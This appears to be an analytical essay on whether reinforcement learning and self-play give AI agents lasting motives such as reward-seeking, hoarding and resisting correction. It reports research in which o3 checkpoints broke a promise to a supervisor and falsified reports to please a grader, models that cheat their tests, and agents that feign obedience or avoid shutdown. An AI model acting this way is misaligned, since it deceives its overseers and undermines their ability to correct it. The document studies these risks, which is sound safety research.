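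### Gradient descent and natural selection

One objection to reasoning from evolution is that neural networks learn differently. Natural selection changes genes, which influence behaviour only indirectly, by shaping how a brain develops and learns. Genes could not specify the right response to every situation, so animals evolved broad drives such as hunger. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the result. It can therefore strengthen a particular response in a particular situation without relying on a broad drive to produce it.

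The Price equation resolves part of this objection because it applies whenever some variants become more common than others, whatever the process. What we know about how traits spread in evolution can therefore also apply to networks. Networks complicate the calculation, because training on one action also changes the probability of similar actions, but the full equation has a second term for traits that change as they are passed on.

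However, the equation does not explain why an agent behaves as it does. An agent that grabs resources out of routine and one that wants resources can win equally often, so both fit the same figures. The objection therefore weakens Ngo's third premise more than his second. Animals evolved drives partly because evolution could not control their behaviour more directly, as gradient descent can with agents.

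### What varied training favours

Most of what the agents in earlier sections learned looks like tactics specific to one game, which is another reason to doubt that useful behaviours become motives. The racing drones slowed down once their rival had crashed, and the hiders left spare boxes unlocked until seekers began to ride them. But each of these agents trained in a single game, which did little to reward learning anything more general, and a general AI would need much more varied training.

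*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

Practising many games can favour a general strategy over tricks that each work in only one. Suppose an agent begins by trying a trick specific to the current game fifty times as often as a general strategy that works in every game. If it practises only one game, the trick succeeds fifty times as often and gets fifty times the reinforcement. If it divides the same amount of practice equally among 100 games, each needing its own trick, any one trick gets only 1% of the practice. The general strategy is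 still reinforced in every game, so it gets twice as much reinforcement as any single trick. With fifty games, the two get equal reinforcement.

*Physics of RL* analyzes a toy model and finds a similar relationship for reward-seeking. The less likely an agent initially is to reason about reward, the more varied its training must be before such reasoning dominates. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the variety required against that initial likelihood is roughly a straight line. Both this model and the calculation above assume that practicing a general strategy in one game strengthens it in the others. The hide-and-seek transfer tests suggest that real networks may not share skills between games so easily.

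The prediction implies that the kind of variety in a self-play agent's training matters. If training varies the map, the pieces and the opponents but always rewards coming out ahead, "find the other side's weakness" and "do whatever earns reward" are both useful in every game. Training then favors neither, and an agent that learned the first could fit the profile of an evolved competitor.

Suppose that 60 of 100 games reward beating the other player and 40 reward sharing with it. An agent that always competes does badly in the 40, while one that works out what each game rewards can do well in all of them. Varied rules therefore favour seeking reward over competing for its own sake. The StarCraft league had varied opponents but only one game, so it lacked this pressure. This is an inference from the prediction, and van der Weij and colleagues did not test it on competing agents.

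A reward-seeker could still be dangerous, because its behavior would depend on what it took the reward to be. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the idea to agents that seek other things connected with their own selection. It argues that these goals, like reward, are natural hypotheses because they are simple and need no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. For example, a very capable agent trained like those in capture the flag might aim for high internal reward, winning matches or being copied. The real agents saw only a game screen and had no way to learn about the copying, but a general AI could know about it if it had read about its own training.

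### Whether later training removes a motive

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how long an early goal lasts. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. After 3 million steps, most of the agents trained for another 3 million with a second goal object. The researchers then placed each of 108 agents in mazes with two objects, some with colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

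The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, given that nothing in the training had required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, the agent more often chose the object with the higher score. This is some evidence for Ngo's third premise, because it shows that reinforcement learning can produce stable preferences that carry over to new choices. But the new choices were between coloured shapes in the same kind of maze, which is a much smaller step than going from a simulated world to a company.

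Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even when the two goals had no colour or shape in common. This supports Ngo's fourth premise, and more strongly because the second stage was as long as the first, whereas Ngo has a much shorter one in mind. However, the first goal object did not appear in the second stage of these runs, so training never penalised agents for pursuing it. By contrast, developers training an AI chief executive not to hoard would penalise hoarding whenever they saw it.

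Even then, the agent has more options than the two Ngo considers. It might stop hoarding in situations that look like running a company but keep the habit elsewhere, without planning to deceive anyone. Feigning obedience requires the agent to want resources, look far ahead, and understand that its developers would correct it if they knew. An agent that already does all three needs only one more inference, but all three are a lot to assume. A habit that disappears only in some situations is still a risk, because it could return in an unfamiliar one. But the agent would not be trying to hide it, so testing in many different situations would be more likely to reveal it than to reveal feigned obedience.

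### Rewarding obedience from the start

Designers choose the worlds and rewards, so they need not train agents in a world that rewards hoarding. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) supports this objection with a theoretical model of how agents resolve conflicts between objectives. When selection copies agents according to their behaviour, the trade-offs that persist are the ones the environment rewards. But this also means that selection produces good conduct only to the extent that the environment actually rewards it.

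Designers may not know what their environment rewards. The hide-and-seek researchers did not expect box surfing, even though they wrote the rules. Penalising bad behaviour is also hard because, as Ngo notes, it is unclear what counts as bad behaviour in a simulation. For example, locking a ramp away from another team harms nobody, and the designers may want agents to learn the planning it requires.

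Ngo therefore proposes rewarding a motive instead of particular acts. People, or characters representing them, would give the agents instructions throughout the long first stage. Agents would get a large reward for obeying and a large penalty for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents otherwise want, so a food-gathering agent might have to give its food away. The instructions don't have to resemble real work, and some could even be for things nobody would want done in reality, so that the rewarded acts have nothing in common except that a person asked for them.

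The instructions should also come clearly and directly from people. Evolution never made humans want to spread their genes as such, and Ngo suggests that the concept was too abstract to become one of our motives. "Do what this person says" should be easier to learn. In reply to a comment, he explained that he meant obeying the spirit of an instruction and not just its wording.

The comments on the post raise several difficulties. If a program judges obedience, agents will learn to satisfy the program. Agents told to jump, and scored on how long they stay off the ground, might learn to jump off cliffs. Agents might also learn to imitate people's instructions, for instance by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". The others would then learn to distrust any instruction that did not match the exact format they knew, which would prepare them poorly for taking orders from real people.

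The most serious objection to Ngo's remedy is that an agent that already wants to survive and gather resources may follow instructions only because doing so helps it do both. Ngo reasons the same way about the chief executive. Such an agent would have no reason to keep obeying once nobody could punish it or withhold resources from it.

Ngo suggests in reply that the difference between training agents to be obedient and training them to be chief executives might be like the difference between starting a new task 20% of the way through training and starting it 99% of the way through. He thinks 99% is probably an underestimate, since the last 10,000 years of civilisation are far less than 1% of the time since the first mammals. Designers can also write instructions that oppose the agents' earlier motives, which is much harder to do within a chief executive's job. Ngo still agreed that the objection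 was a concern.

Brown and Young's experiment offers some support for both parts of this answer. When the two goal objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably. The shared feature also kept agents from learning to value the new feature. For example, an agent trained to reach a red cross and then a red ring would learn to value the ring shape less than if the cross had been black. By analogy, an agent that already values resources, and receives resources for obeying, may learn to value them more without learning much about obedience. Instructions that require the agent to give up resources avoid this problem.

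These measures do not solve the whole problem. If an instruction conflicts with everything else the agent wants, the reward for obeying has to outweigh the loss. The agent could learn to value obedience or whatever produces the reward, and starting earlier gives it more time to learn either. Both kinds of agent would behave the same way during training. Researchers have recently found signs of reward-seeking in language models.

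### Assistants that learn to please their grader

The obvious comparison for an agent trained by self-play is a language model trained to help people. Much of that training is now reinforcement learning, in which a usually automated grader scores the model's work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes a model pursue the grader's approval instead of what its developers or users want. Either motive produces the same behaviour when the grader approves of what developers or users want, so the researchers made the two conflict.

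They took versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different points in a single training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader preferred one thing and another authority, such as the user, preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If f is a feature of the model's output, the measure is

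grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite).

The gap is zero if a model ignores both authorities, positive if it sides with the grader, and negative if it sides with the other authority. The researchers instilled the beliefs through training because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test.

In one task, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the work without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

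| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the first column of results, the late version usually did what it thought the grader rewarded, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. It had broken the promise about as often before reading any documents. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could avoid negative consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

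The trend also appeared in stylistic choices, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents described conflicts among users, developers and a fictional European regulation, the gaps changed comparatively little. The training therefore seems to have made the model more sensitive to its grader in particular, rather than to authority in general.

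To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that others had trained to cheat on its tests. On one coding measure, the original model, gpt-oss-120b, had an average gap of 33 points, and the cheating one had a gap of 86. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less.

These versions of o3 were unfinished, so the results don't show how the released model treated its users. The effect also may not occur in other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Both results could be correct if reward-seeking needs longer or more varied training, as van der Weij and colleagues' prediction might suggest, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell whether that is the reason.

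Training against bad behaviour may not remove reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues' shorter account of the work, points out that such training might change only what the model believes the grader rewards. A model that stops lying because it has learned that graders punish lies does not necessarily value honesty. Such a model resembles Ngo's chief executive, except that it need not have a long-term plan. It may want approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, and the grader gap does not distinguish between the two.

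### The four marks compared

The profiles in the first section describe an ideal assistant, and real training may produce something else. The table compares what each kind of training would tend to reinforce if developers added nothing to correct it.

| Mark | Competitive self-play | Reinforcement learning with a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of other agents | Finding rivals' weaknesses, and helping partners where the game rewards it | Whatever the grader rewards, often with no other agent present |
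| Honesty | Misleading others when they cannot see the facts and their interests conflict | Telling the truth when the grader rewards it |
| Appetite for resources | Taking or blocking whatever rivals could use, if it is scarce | Using whatever improves the result of the current task |
| Acceptance of correction | Nothing, unless the world includes someone who can overrule the agent | Compliance that the grader can see |

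The clearest difference is in how the agent treats others. In a zero-sum game, an agent can always gain from an opponent's weakness, but a model solving graded mathematics problems has no opponent. It may find weaknesses in the grader, as the cheating models did, but this gives it less practice at exploiting people or other AIs. Varied games could narrow the difference by also rewarding cooperation.

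An agent among rivals can also gain by keeping resources it does not need, because a rival might otherwise use them. A model working alone gains nothing from this, though it may still take more than it should to finish a task. If its tasks lasted for months and each depended on what it had saved, it could face the same pressure to hoard even without rivals.

The two differ in honesty much less than their names suggest. The evolved competitor tells the truth when doing so benefits it, which also fairly describes the late version of o3 in the promise test, even though that model had no rival to beat. Self-play might even produce more honest agents if they met repeatedly and could punish lies, though, as an earlier section explained, that honesty might not extend to people. A grader has the advantage of representing people's interests, but it can reward only honesty it can check.

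The fourth mark, acceptance of correction, is the hardest to predict. Ordinary self-play does not train an agent to resist correction, but an agent with a lasting motive to win would have a reason to, because it could not win if someone switched it off. An assistant has at least practised doing what people ask, but if it learned to do so only for approval, it might stop when it believed nobody was grading it.

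Researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method to test this in language models. They would use documents to teach one copy of a model that graders reward accepting a shutdown, and another that graders reward avoiding it. Both copies would believe that their developers wanted them to accept. An agent trained in a simulated world might not be able to read such documents, so experimenters could instead stop training it, let it see other agents disobey without penalty, and then tell it to hand over its resources.
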